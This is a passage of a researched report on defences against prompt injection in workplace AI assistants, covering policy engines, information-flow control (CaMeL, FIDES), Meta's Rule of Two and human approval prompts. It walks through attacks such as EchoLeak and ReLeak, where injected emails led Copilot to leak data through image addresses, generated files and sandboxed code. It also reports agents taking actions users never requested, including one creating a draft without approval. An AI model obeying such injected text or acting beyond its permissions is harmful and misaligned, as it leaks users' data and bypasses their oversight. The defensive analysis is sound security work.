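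In November, *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) proposed a rule based on the organisation's existing permissions. An action may go ahead only if everyone whose information influenced it is allowed to perform that action. If the customer's ticket leads the assistant to change another customer's record, Conflux refuses, because the customer has no permission to change that record. Conflux doesn't need to recognise the ticket's text as an injection. The rule resembles the remedy relayed by David C, which is to reduce an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Unlike that remedy, Conflux comes with a mathematical proof.

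The proof assumes that the system has a complete record of who influenced each action. If an employee pastes the customer's text into a new document and the system records only her as its author, the protection fails. The proof also does not cover messages, which Conflux handles through separate rules on visibility and consent. Conflux's AgentDojo runs only read data, so they did not test whether it blocks harmful changes.

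Conflux could also block ordinary work. Under a strict reading, it would stop the assistant from saving its summary of ticket 4417, because the customer influenced the summary and isn't allowed to write internal notes. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order of work so that the assistant acts before it reads text that would restrict it. That can't help here, since the assistant has to read the ticket before summarising it.

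### Who writes the policy

These engines need little computing time. Muruaga's took 0.24 milliseconds or less for 99% of its checks on an otherwise idle laptop. It takes more work to decide what the engines should allow.

For AgentDojo's office workspace, he sorted 32 tools into eight types of action, then wrote seven forbidden pairs and eight longer forbidden sequences. He argues that writing the rules is manageable because their number grows with the number of outcomes the firm wants to prevent, not with the number of tools. But leaving out even one rule can let many attacks through. On InjecAgent, another collection of injection tests, his engine blocked every attempt to steal data, but when he removed a single forbidden pair, 39.9% of those attempts succeeded. He also acknowledges that different security teams may write different rules for the same tools.

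Hand-written rules also block some useful work. Muruaga measured how many user tasks an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in AgentDojo:

| Setting | No defence | Bounded Agents, strict | Bounded Agents, with simulated approvals | Older Progent, hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 59.7% |
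| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% | not reported |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% | not reported |

Across all four settings, Bounded Agents lowered the task success rate by 13.9 percentage points in strict mode and by 8.6 when a simulated person approved some of the refused actions. Progent's hand-written rules lowered it by about eight points in the workspace setting and nine in banking. An office would notice losses of this size, and staff whose tasks fail will ask for looser rules.

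Progent generates its rules because Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to write them by hand for every possible task. They report that the generated policies reduced user task completion only marginally or not at all when there was no attack. Muruaga tested different policies on a different model, so both findings can be right.

A generated policy may be wrong or reflect something an attacker wrote. Progent guards against this by basing the initial policy only on the user's request and using a solver to catch every expansion. With GPT-4o as the assistant, attack success stayed below 5% whichever model wrote the policies, but only the best of those models brought it down to 1%. Shi and colleagues accept that an ambiguous request, or a user who approves the wrong expansion, can still produce a policy that allows too much.

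Sharma and colleagues argue instead that a mistranslated task will usually cause an unnecessary question, not a harmful payment, because PAuth stops and asks about every call that doesn't match its rules. A mistaken rule would cause harm only if it matched the attacker's call exactly. This argument is persuasive for account numbers and amounts, but less so for vaguer requests, where a model may misread the task in a way that an attacker could predict. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem.

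SEAgent replaces some of the rule-writing with labelling. Ji and colleagues had a model label the tools and people check the labels. On API-Bank, a set of tool-using tasks without attacks, average accuracy was 68.29% with SEAgent and 72.97% without it. On the tasks that needed two tools, accuracy fell from 74.39% without SEAgent to 50.00% with it. In a separate run with simplified tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two, both because the assistant had consulted Wikipedia before making a sensitive change. Ji and colleagues say labelling Wikipedia as trusted would prevent such errors, but that label would also exempt a site that almost anyone can edit.

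Conflux needs no new rules, but it inherits every mistake in the existing ones. If all staff can change a shared price list, Conflux will let a message from any colleague's hijacked account influence a change to it. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how much useful work their system preserves.

For the invented firm, the best choice depends on how often a task recurs. Staff ask for ticket summaries every day, so four hand-written rules are soon worth the effort. The firm could also write a few permanent prohibitions, such as no payments to new accounts, and let a model generate narrower policies for unusual requests. Before enforcing these rules, the firm could run them in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked. Muruaga's engine has such a mode for its check on whether an action fits the declared task. From a month of logs, the firm could see which rules would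 interfere with ordinary work before staff start asking for exceptions.

### When a permitted action does the harm

Suppose the injection in ticket 4417 targets the model's summary instead of another customer's data. It leads the model to write that the firm has promised a full refund. The model reads the ticket and saves the summary as an internal note on it, and the rules allow both calls. The next day, a colleague reads the note and pays the customer. The engine can check which ticket the note belongs to and who will see it, but not whether the note is true.

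Muruaga's results show how often attacks that use only allowed actions can succeed after other attacks fail. InjecAgent includes 510 attacks that aim to do direct harm instead of stealing data. With his engine on, 60.4% of them still succeeded, because each needed only one action that the assistant was allowed to take. In his AgentDojo tests with inserted calls, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. In 14 of these, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task, and 12 of the 14 created a calendar event.

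Finer rules would catch some of these. Progent could restrict a calendar event to the guests the user named, and PAuth could restrict it to the exact time. Neither can help much when the task leaves the choice to the assistant. For example, two of AgentDojo's attacks try to make the assistant recommend a different but genuine hotel. Shi and colleagues left both out of their tests, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it and fool a person as well. That is a fair reason not to blame Progent, but the 1.0% figure therefore excludes attacks of this kind.

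Buckley and Schroeder de Witt state the same limit. Their proof covers people who influence actions they have no permission to take, but not attackers who use authority they already hold. Permission to make a payment also doesn't mean the recipient or the amount is safe.

The firm has to prevent the false refund at another step. It could require whoever pays refunds to find the original promise in the firm's sent mail, which the customer couldn't have written.

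## Keeping untrusted text, private data and outbound routes apart

A policy engine can refuse a tool call, but data can also leave an organisation without a tool call. If an assistant's answer contains an image, the user's browser may load it from an outside server as soon as the answer appears. If the image's address includes a confidential number, whoever runs that server receives the number with the request. An outbound route is any path by which data can leave.

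### EchoLeak and ReLeak

EchoLeak, which researchers at Aim Labs made public in June 2025, used a route of this kind. An outsider sent an employee an email containing an injection. When the employee later asked Microsoft 365 Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with the employee's own files. The injection then led the model to put confidential information in the address of an image. This is a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the assistant normally. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the attack could take anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from mail, files and chats.

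The same research group now belongs to Cato Networks, a network-security company. On 3 December 2026 it published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot, which Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents as a sequel to EchoLeak. Each began with an email and could reach whatever the victim's Microsoft 365 permissions allowed, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They differed in how the data left:

| Attack | Access used | Outbound route | Microsoft's fix |
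|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | The user's mail, files, chats and conversation history | An image in Copilot's answer that loaded automatically | Before publication in June 2025 |
| ReLeak, by image | Mail, documents and other data open to the user | An image address that Microsoft's Bing service fetched | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, by document | The same | A link in a file Copilot had generated, which Microsoft's background services opened | 11 November 2026 |
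| ReLeak, by code | The same | Code that Copilot ran, which contacted an outside server | 17 September 2026 |

Nobody has reported a real theft by any of these routes. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers, and Cato said it knew of none affected by ReLeak. But the researchers reported the three ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, so the image route stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it.

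In all four attacks, Copilot retrieved only data the employee was entitled to read, and the harm came from passing it to somebody who wasn't. Correct permissions would still have limited the loss. After the clean-up, an attacker who targeted the invented firm's analyst could no longer take the salary spreadsheet but could still take her mailbox and the confidential files she needs for her work.

### Closing the routes

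Ravia wrote that, to his knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Microsoft has since previewed its rule that keeps outside mail away from Copilot. A firm that needs its assistant to read some outside mail can still exclude that mail from its most sensitive sessions. The six people in human resources could use one assistant for pay, with no access to outside mail, and another for reading CVs, with no access to payroll. The two assistants would need separate sessions, because text the model has already read stays in its context. Excluding mail isn't enough if the payroll assistant can also open support tickets, web pages or files that outsiders have shared.

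The next step is to stop links and images from loading automatically. The assistant's software can strip images from answers and show links as plain text, or load them only from approved addresses. The rule has to cover more than the user's browser. In ReLeak, Microsoft's own services fetched some of the addresses, and Punto Informatico reports that the link in a generated file could send data out even after the chat had ended. A customer can't fix those services, but it can ask the vendor which of them open addresses the model has written.

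Some assistants have to open web pages. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests letting them open only addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones the model has composed. The model then can't write a salary into an address, but its choice of page can still leak a little information. If an attacker could see which of 1,024 pages the assistant opened, each visit would reveal ten bits, and two visits would be enough to reveal a six-digit salary. Serving pages from a stored copy prevents this because no request reaches the outside site.

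An assistant that runs code to analyse spreadsheets should do so in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with no network access. Microsoft's documentation said that Copilot's sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, according to Punto Informatico, but the researchers' code still got a request out. If code needs the internet, the firm can restrict where it connects. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, has settings for permitted domains and permitted types of web request. Allowing only requests that fetch pages would not be enough, because a page's address can carry data out.

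All these measures leave one model both reading untrusted text and choosing actions. Splitting those jobs between two models is more thorough. In the invented firm, a model without tools could read each ticket and return one of three words: "late", "damaged" or "refund". A second model, which never sees the ticket, could then act on that word. A dishonest customer could get a ticket put in the wrong category but could not name a file to open. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". The firm would lose some flexibility, since a person would have to handle any ticket that fits none of the three words.

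### The Rule of Two

Meta offers a quick way to decide which of these separations a system needs. Its rule lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have at most two of these three properties in any session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but covers more, because C includes changing records even when no data leaves.

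Meta applies the rule to an email assistant in three ways. An assistant that can see private data and send email reads mail only from trustworthy senders. One that can read anybody's mail and send email works in a test environment with no private data. One that can read anybody's mail and see private data sends email only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might research a question on the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Meta describes this as a one-way switch. If the agent regained the ability to send, an injection it had read on the web could make it send out any private data it had opened since.

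Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). That label is too strong, because an agent with no private data can still read an injection and post spam in public, and an assistant that can't send anything can still give the analyst a false summary. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address spam or misinformation in answers, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it.

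Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, objects that removing untrusted input limits what the agent can do, while asking for approval makes users responsible for catching problems, which they often fail to do. Meta partly agrees, accepting that people may confirm a warning without reading it and that approval poorly suits work that runs in the background.

Counting properties by session can also miss text that carries over between sessions. Suppose the assistant summarises ticket 4417 and saves the summary as an internal note. The next day, another assistant treats internal notes as trustworthy, opens private files and sends mail. Its session would be counted as having only B and C, even though the note may repeat an injection from the customer's ticket.

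The rule is still worth using at the design stage because it makes the designer state which property the system lacks and what keeps that property out. Meta reports no test of how much the rule reduces successful attacks.

### What Lockdown Mode leaves open

OpenAI sells something close to a ready-made switch for property C. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting for business customers in February, and the company extended it to personal accounts in June. The setting turns off or limits features that could send data out, and it does so by fixed rules, so a persuasive injection can't talk a model out of applying them. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page, lists the effects:

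| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images in answers | May not appear, and ChatGPT may not retrieve any from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users cannot let it access the network |
| Downloading files for analysis | Off |
| Uploaded files, memory and shared conversations | No change |
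| Connected apps in a managed workspace | Administrators decide |
| Network access in Codex | No change |

Connected apps matter most for a company. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable them in managed workspaces, so an administrator who assumes it blocks every outbound route could leave the widest one open. OpenAI advises against using untrusted apps at all, and against write actions whose results an attacker might see. Replying to a support ticket is one such action, because the customer reads the reply. OpenAI considers reading from a trusted app less risky, though the app may still supply the data an attacker wants.

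On personal and small-business accounts, users can switch the mode off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, administrators assign it through a role. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the mode stops data theft, and says an injection in an uploaded file could still distort an answer. It also says most users don't need the setting. A payroll team or a board secretary probably does, because losing live browsing would matter little to them, while a leak would do the firm serious harm.

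### Tracking data with two labels

Lockdown Mode applies the same restrictions whether or not a chat contains anything private. Information-flow control is more selective because it tracks where data came from and uses that to decide where the data may go.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One is trusted or untrusted, and the other is public or private. When the software combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was untrusted, and private if either was private. They write this combination with the symbol ⊔:

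(trusted, private) ⊔ (untrusted, public) = (untrusted, private)

Suppose the analyst asks her assistant to answer a late-delivery ticket using the firm's refund policy. The salary spreadsheet is still open to all staff, and the ticket contains a prompt injection.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of everything the model has read |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst makes her request | trusted, public | trusted, public |
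| The assistant opens the internal refund policy | trusted, private | trusted, private |
| It opens the customer's ticket | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The injection leads it to open the salary spreadsheet | trusted, private | untrusted, private |
| The model proposes a reply containing salaries | untrusted, private | The software refuses to send it |

The software applies two rules before it sends anything. An action with consequences must come from a trusted context, and private data may go only to people allowed to read it. The reply breaks both rules, so the software can block it without detecting the injection or identifying the numbers as salaries.

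Unfortunately, it would also refuse a legitimate reply, because once the assistant has opened the ticket, everything the model writes for the rest of the session is untrusted.

More detailed labels solve part of the problem. The software can replace the label "private" with a list of permitted readers, and when it combines data from two sources, keep only the people on both lists. If the firm marks the refund policy as open to customers, a reply based on the policy and a customer's own ticket may go to that customer. If the reply also draws on salary data, she is no longer a permitted reader. This is the same as requiring everyone who sees an output to have access to all its sources.

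The reply would still break the trust rule, because the model decided to send it after reading the ticket. The systems CaMeL and FIDES deal with this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions.

### CaMeL

Both systems build on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, adds labels to this arrangement.

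Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of the Python language.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns the fact in a fixed form, such as an email address.
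4. The interpreter stores each value with a record of where it came from and who may read it. These records are called capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a written policy checks the call and the records, then allows or denies it.

One of their example plans finds Bob's address in a chat channel and sends him a message. In simplified form, it reads:

```
messages = read_channel("general")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
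send_message(to = address, text = "Meeting at 3pm")
```

The privileged model wrote this program before the interpreter fetched the messages, so an injection in the channel can't add a line to it. The injection can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Separating the models doesn't prevent that, but a policy can, because CaMeL has recorded that the address came from messages other people wrote. CaMeL can then block the outgoing message or ask the user to confirm it, as TechSpot explains.

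The guarantee is therefore that untrusted text can't change which actions the plan contains, and can supply the details of an action only where a policy permits. The second part depends on how well the policies are written. If a policy let messages go to any address, the attacker could redirect this one.

Reports of CaMeL's results on AgentDojo agree that it improves security but differ on how it affects task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says it eliminates nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on five models and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but it also caused the largest fall in completed tasks on four of the models.

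Several of these researchers also developed ROPE, a rival defence in the same comparison, so they have an interest in the result. They tested mostly small, cheap models, which may be worse at writing the programs that CaMeL relies on. Even so, a firm should expect a noticeable loss and measure it on its own tasks. It should also expect delays, since *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that only filter text or adjust the prompt.

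CaMeL's main advantage is that attackers gain little by rewording their injections. Ma and colleagues had a model rewrite injections repeatedly, told only which ones had worked. Against PIGuard, a filter that had stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini, the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording can't defeat CaMeL if its policies are correct, because it tracks where text came from instead of judging whether the text looks malicious.

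The drawback is that the privileged model must plan without seeing the data. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* points out that the model cannot plan when a user asks the assistant to do whatever an email requests. A plan can include alternatives, however. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before any model looks at a screenshot, the planner writes branches for what might appear on the screen. This helps only with situations the planner can foresee.

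CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement such as "every incident ticket must eventually be closed or escalated". CaMeLoT adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. If a plan would disconnect a computer without the incident team's approval, the checker returns the offending sequence and the privileged model can try again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

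### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to plan one step at a time. Its planning model can see the results of earlier steps, but the software hides any untrusted field, such as the body of an email, and gives the model only a name for it. The model can pass the hidden text to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the text, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policies restrict what it does next.

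A user might ask FIDES to check her latest three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. It can do so in five steps:

1. It fetches the emails and hides the untrusted text.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. It opens that answer.
4. If the answer is "yes", it has the quarantined model extract the date, time and guests, and keeps these hidden.
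5. It creates the event, and the software fills in the hidden details.

The planning model has received one bit of untrusted information, which is too little to hold an instruction. A choice among eight permitted tasks would give it three bits. The organisation decides how much untrusted information to accept. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar.

The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, concerns copying. Imagine two versions of an organisation's data, d₁ and d₂, with identical public parts but different private parts. Let g be the sequence of changes the assistant makes in one run, and let ≈ mean "the public parts match". Explicit secrecy requires that

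if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Running the same steps on different private data must produce the same publicly visible results, so the steps can't have copied anything private into a public place.

The guarantee doesn't cover what somebody could infer from the assistant's choice of steps. If it books a large hall when redundancies are going ahead and a small room when they aren't, anyone who sees the booking learns the decision, even though no message mentions it. Twenty such yes-or-no choices could identify one value among a million. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee but concluded that it would rule out nearly every publicly visible action after the assistant had read something private. The guarantee also doesn't cover differences in timing and message size.

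On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none against FIDES with the checks on. Costa and colleagues adjusted these counts by hand. AgentDojo had counted three successes with the checks on, but they judged that none was real. They also used AgentDojo's list of attacks to assign the labels, marking a type of field as untrusted if any attack used it. The zero is good evidence that the software enforces its labels, but a firm has to label its own data without knowing where the attacks will come from.

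The protection made the assistant much less useful, even when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks completed, no attack | Ordinary assistant, no checks | Ordinary assistant with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Simple average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

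Costa and colleagues call the loss of 34 percentage points "modest", which is hard to accept. Their claim is easier to defend for o1, which reasons for longer before it answers. o1 handled hidden values more reliably and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better.

A better model can't remove every failure, though. In 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, the right action depends on the content of the data. Some banking tasks require the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once FIDES has opened the file, it won't schedule a payment, as its designers intended. A person who couldn't tell who had written the file would have the same difficulty, but could call someone to check.

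### What the guarantees assume

Both systems need correct labels. Costa and colleagues inferred an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. A message from a colleague's hijacked account would probably carry a trusted label. Costa and colleagues suggest that an organisation might upgrade a document to "trusted" after an injection detector has passed it, but warn that this can weaken the guarantee. If the detector misses an injection, the software will treat the attacker's text as trusted from then on.

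The systems also treat the user's own request as trusted. If an employee pastes in a customer's email that contains an injection, the system treats the injected instructions as hers. The system described by Costa and colleagues also trusts tool descriptions, so a connector from a careless or dishonest supplier could mislead the planning model directly.

Hidden text can still mislead people by making the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, which the assistant then sends to the right recipient. The firm could require every detail of an action to come from trusted data, but then the assistant could no longer send summaries of outside mail.

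Finally, the software must check every outbound route. By default, Costa and colleagues treat an answer to the user as harmless and check only tool calls. EchoLeak sent data out through an answer, so a firm that used FIDES would also have to check answers before displaying them or stop them from loading images. ReLeak's code route exposes a similar gap. Microsoft's documentation described Copilot's sandbox as closed to the network. If the software had labelled the sandbox that way, it could have followed correct rules in allowing private data in, and the code could still have sent that data out.

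## Asking people to approve actions

Fixed rules can't settle every case. For example, the invented firm's assistant may need to email a customer, and no rule can check whether the firm wants her to have the figures in that email. The software can instead pause before a tool call and ask a person to approve it. Injected text may already have compromised the model, but the person still has a chance to reject the call before it does harm. This doesn't protect against zero-click attacks such as EchoLeak, because they involve no step for a person to approve.

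### Which actions deserve a prompt

If the assistant asked for approval before every tool call and each of the firm's 600 staff received 20 prompts a day, they would make 12,000 decisions a day. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people took a median of 16 seconds to answer a bare prompt. At that speed, approvals would take the firm's staff about 54 working hours a day.

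Limiting prompts to the 2% of actions that send data outside the firm leaves 240 decisions a day. Even at 33 seconds each, the median for a much more informative prompt, they would take just over two hours across the whole firm. The average employee would see a prompt every two or three days. Customer support would see more. If its 40 staff received 200 of the 240 prompts, each would answer five a day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses five a day as an example of a manageable load, and contrasts it with 500 a day, at which a tired reviewer approves everything.

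Deleting, paying and changing permissions also merit approval, because they can be hard to reverse. A permission change is easy to overlook, but it can let an outsider read a file later without any further prompt. Some versions of these actions are so rarely legitimate that the firm should refuse them outright. It might divide them like this:

| Action | Ask a person | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data outside | Customer or supplier correspondence | Payroll data |
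| Changing permissions | Sharing a file with another team | Making a file public |
| Deleting | Files that somebody could restore | Backups and audit logs |
| Paying | An approved supplier | A new bank account taken from an email |

AI companies make similar distinctions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI designed its Operator agent to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, require active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and decline some high-risk operations. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should be sent to a person for approval.

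### What a prompt has to show

Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A prompt injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then requests approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this final step has no reason to refuse.

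In one study, 80 volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people in each group. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
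| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect probably helped too, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions.

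For the analyst's question about late deliveries, a useful prompt might look like this:

```
Your request:     list last month's late-delivery complaints
Action:           send an email
Recipient:        outside address, never used before
Data:             summary.csv, built from the salary spreadsheet
Read beforehand:  a support ticket written by a customer
```

The last line matters because the recipient and the data don't reveal whether the analyst or an outsider prompted the action. The software can't identify which sentence influenced the model, but it can list the untrusted content the model had read. It should fill in every line from its own records, since a compromised model could describe the email as a routine summary.

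Hossain and colleagues built software that tracks which files went into which others, so that an approval prompt can show this history. In simulated tasks, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Where software can recognise a violation this reliably, the firm should have it refuse the action instead of asking a busy employee to decide.

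### How carefully people read prompts

The best published figures on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything.

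Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline that security researchers call approval fatigue.

The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe actions even with the most basic prompt. But their only task was to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy with another task and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to office work. However, none of their own code was at risk, and Anthropic used the result to justify replacing prompts with an automatic reviewer that it sells.

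Some people stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about how agents handled files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, sometimes because users had turned prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files.

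A firm can look for signs of reviewer fatigue in its logs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving the same share, or whether review time doesn't increase as the actions become more complex. It also recommends rotating reviewers and choosing people who don't benefit from the action they approve. For a large payment, the firm could ask someone in finance instead of the employee who wants the invoice paid.

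Asking people to make fewer, larger decisions may also help. The assistant could show one plan to email three customers, with the text of each message, instead of three prompts. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people would read the plan more closely, although programmers may reject plans because they are poor rather than dangerous. The software would then have to block any message that differed from the approved plan.

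### Deciding in advance

People could also answer some questions once and have the software reuse the answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people without a professional software background. They supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote standing rules to allow, refuse or require a prompt for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

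The standing rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but about 60% of the excessive actions went ahead in the group that used them, compared with about 40% where people approved each action and 46% where the model reviewed them. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when prompted.

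This complicates the case for cutting the firm's prompts to 240. Fewer prompts save time, but they don't guarantee that people will read the rest carefully. Yan compared whole designs, so the study can't show why the group with fewer prompts approved more. The excessive actions also came from the agent, not an attacker. The study does suggest that administrators should set the firm's "never" rules, because most employees will choose "ask" if given the option.

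Another approach is to predict what each person would decide. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, collected valid responses from 203 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided which data it could share with various tools, such as a travel-booking service. The researchers then combined two prediction methods. One gave a language model examples of the person's earlier choices, and the other used the choices of people with similar preferences.

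The predictions matched people's decisions 85.1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made only high-confidence predictions, and was 66.9% for people with no recorded choices. At 85.1% accuracy, the system would get about 36 of the firm's 240 daily decisions wrong.

A system may correctly predict what a person would share and still make an unsafe decision. Participants shared data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed a task needed it. A system that learns from such choices will learn to share too much. An injection that makes an unnecessary request look necessary could then succeed without anyone being asked to approve it. Wu and colleagues studied data sharing, not deletions or payments, and participants had nothing real to lose. Predictions therefore seem better suited to routine, low-risk sharing than to actions the firm has decided need approval.

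### What researchers propose and companies sell

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed systems that let individual users decide what an agent may do. They started with influential papers, followed their citations, collected 30 proposals and excluded nine as out of scope. They classified how each of the remaining 21 lets users state their wishes, turns those wishes into rules and enforces the rules. Michael did most of the classification, with periodic comments from Roesner.

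Three aims recurred:

| Aim | Proposals pursuing it |
|---|---|
| Little effort for the user | 12 |
| Rules with a formal basis, so that their meaning is exact | 11 |
| Deterministic enforcement | 12 |

No proposal fully achieved all three aims, partly because rules in ordinary language are easy to write but ambiguous, while formal rules take more work. Michael and Roesner believe a system could meet all three, and think AC4A and PRUDENTIA, which extends FIDES, come closest. AC4A accepts rules in ordinary language but doesn't fully define their formal basis, while PRUDENTIA has a formal basis but interrupts users often. Michael and Roesner also found that only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

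From late May to early June 2026, they also tried five commercial products. They used new accounts, gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a local folder, and repeated tasks under each available setting. They then withdrew the access and checked whether it had ended.

| Product | User's control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approves each action covered by a permission | No way to turn prompts off or approve in advance |
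| ChatGPT, agent mode | None over its remote browser | Opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Prompts, or optional automatic review | Review was off by default and covered every tool in a session |
| Claude | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | Created an email draft without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Prompts for access to folders | Old sessions kept their access, with no way to withdraw it in the app |

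Michael and Roesner conclude that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they can barely see or control. The clearest example is the Claude result, which they reproduced at least three times in June and July and reported to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a firm that selects "Needs approval" would reasonably expect a person to approve every action. Administrators should test each setting by requesting a few harmless actions and checking that a prompt appears.

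The products have probably changed since then, and the review covered only two companies' agents, so it doesn't show how Microsoft 365 Copilot would perform. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps for individual and team plans. Administrators of enterprise plans will get an email before it becomes their default, so a firm that wants human approval should watch for that message.

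### Whether a model can approve in a person's place

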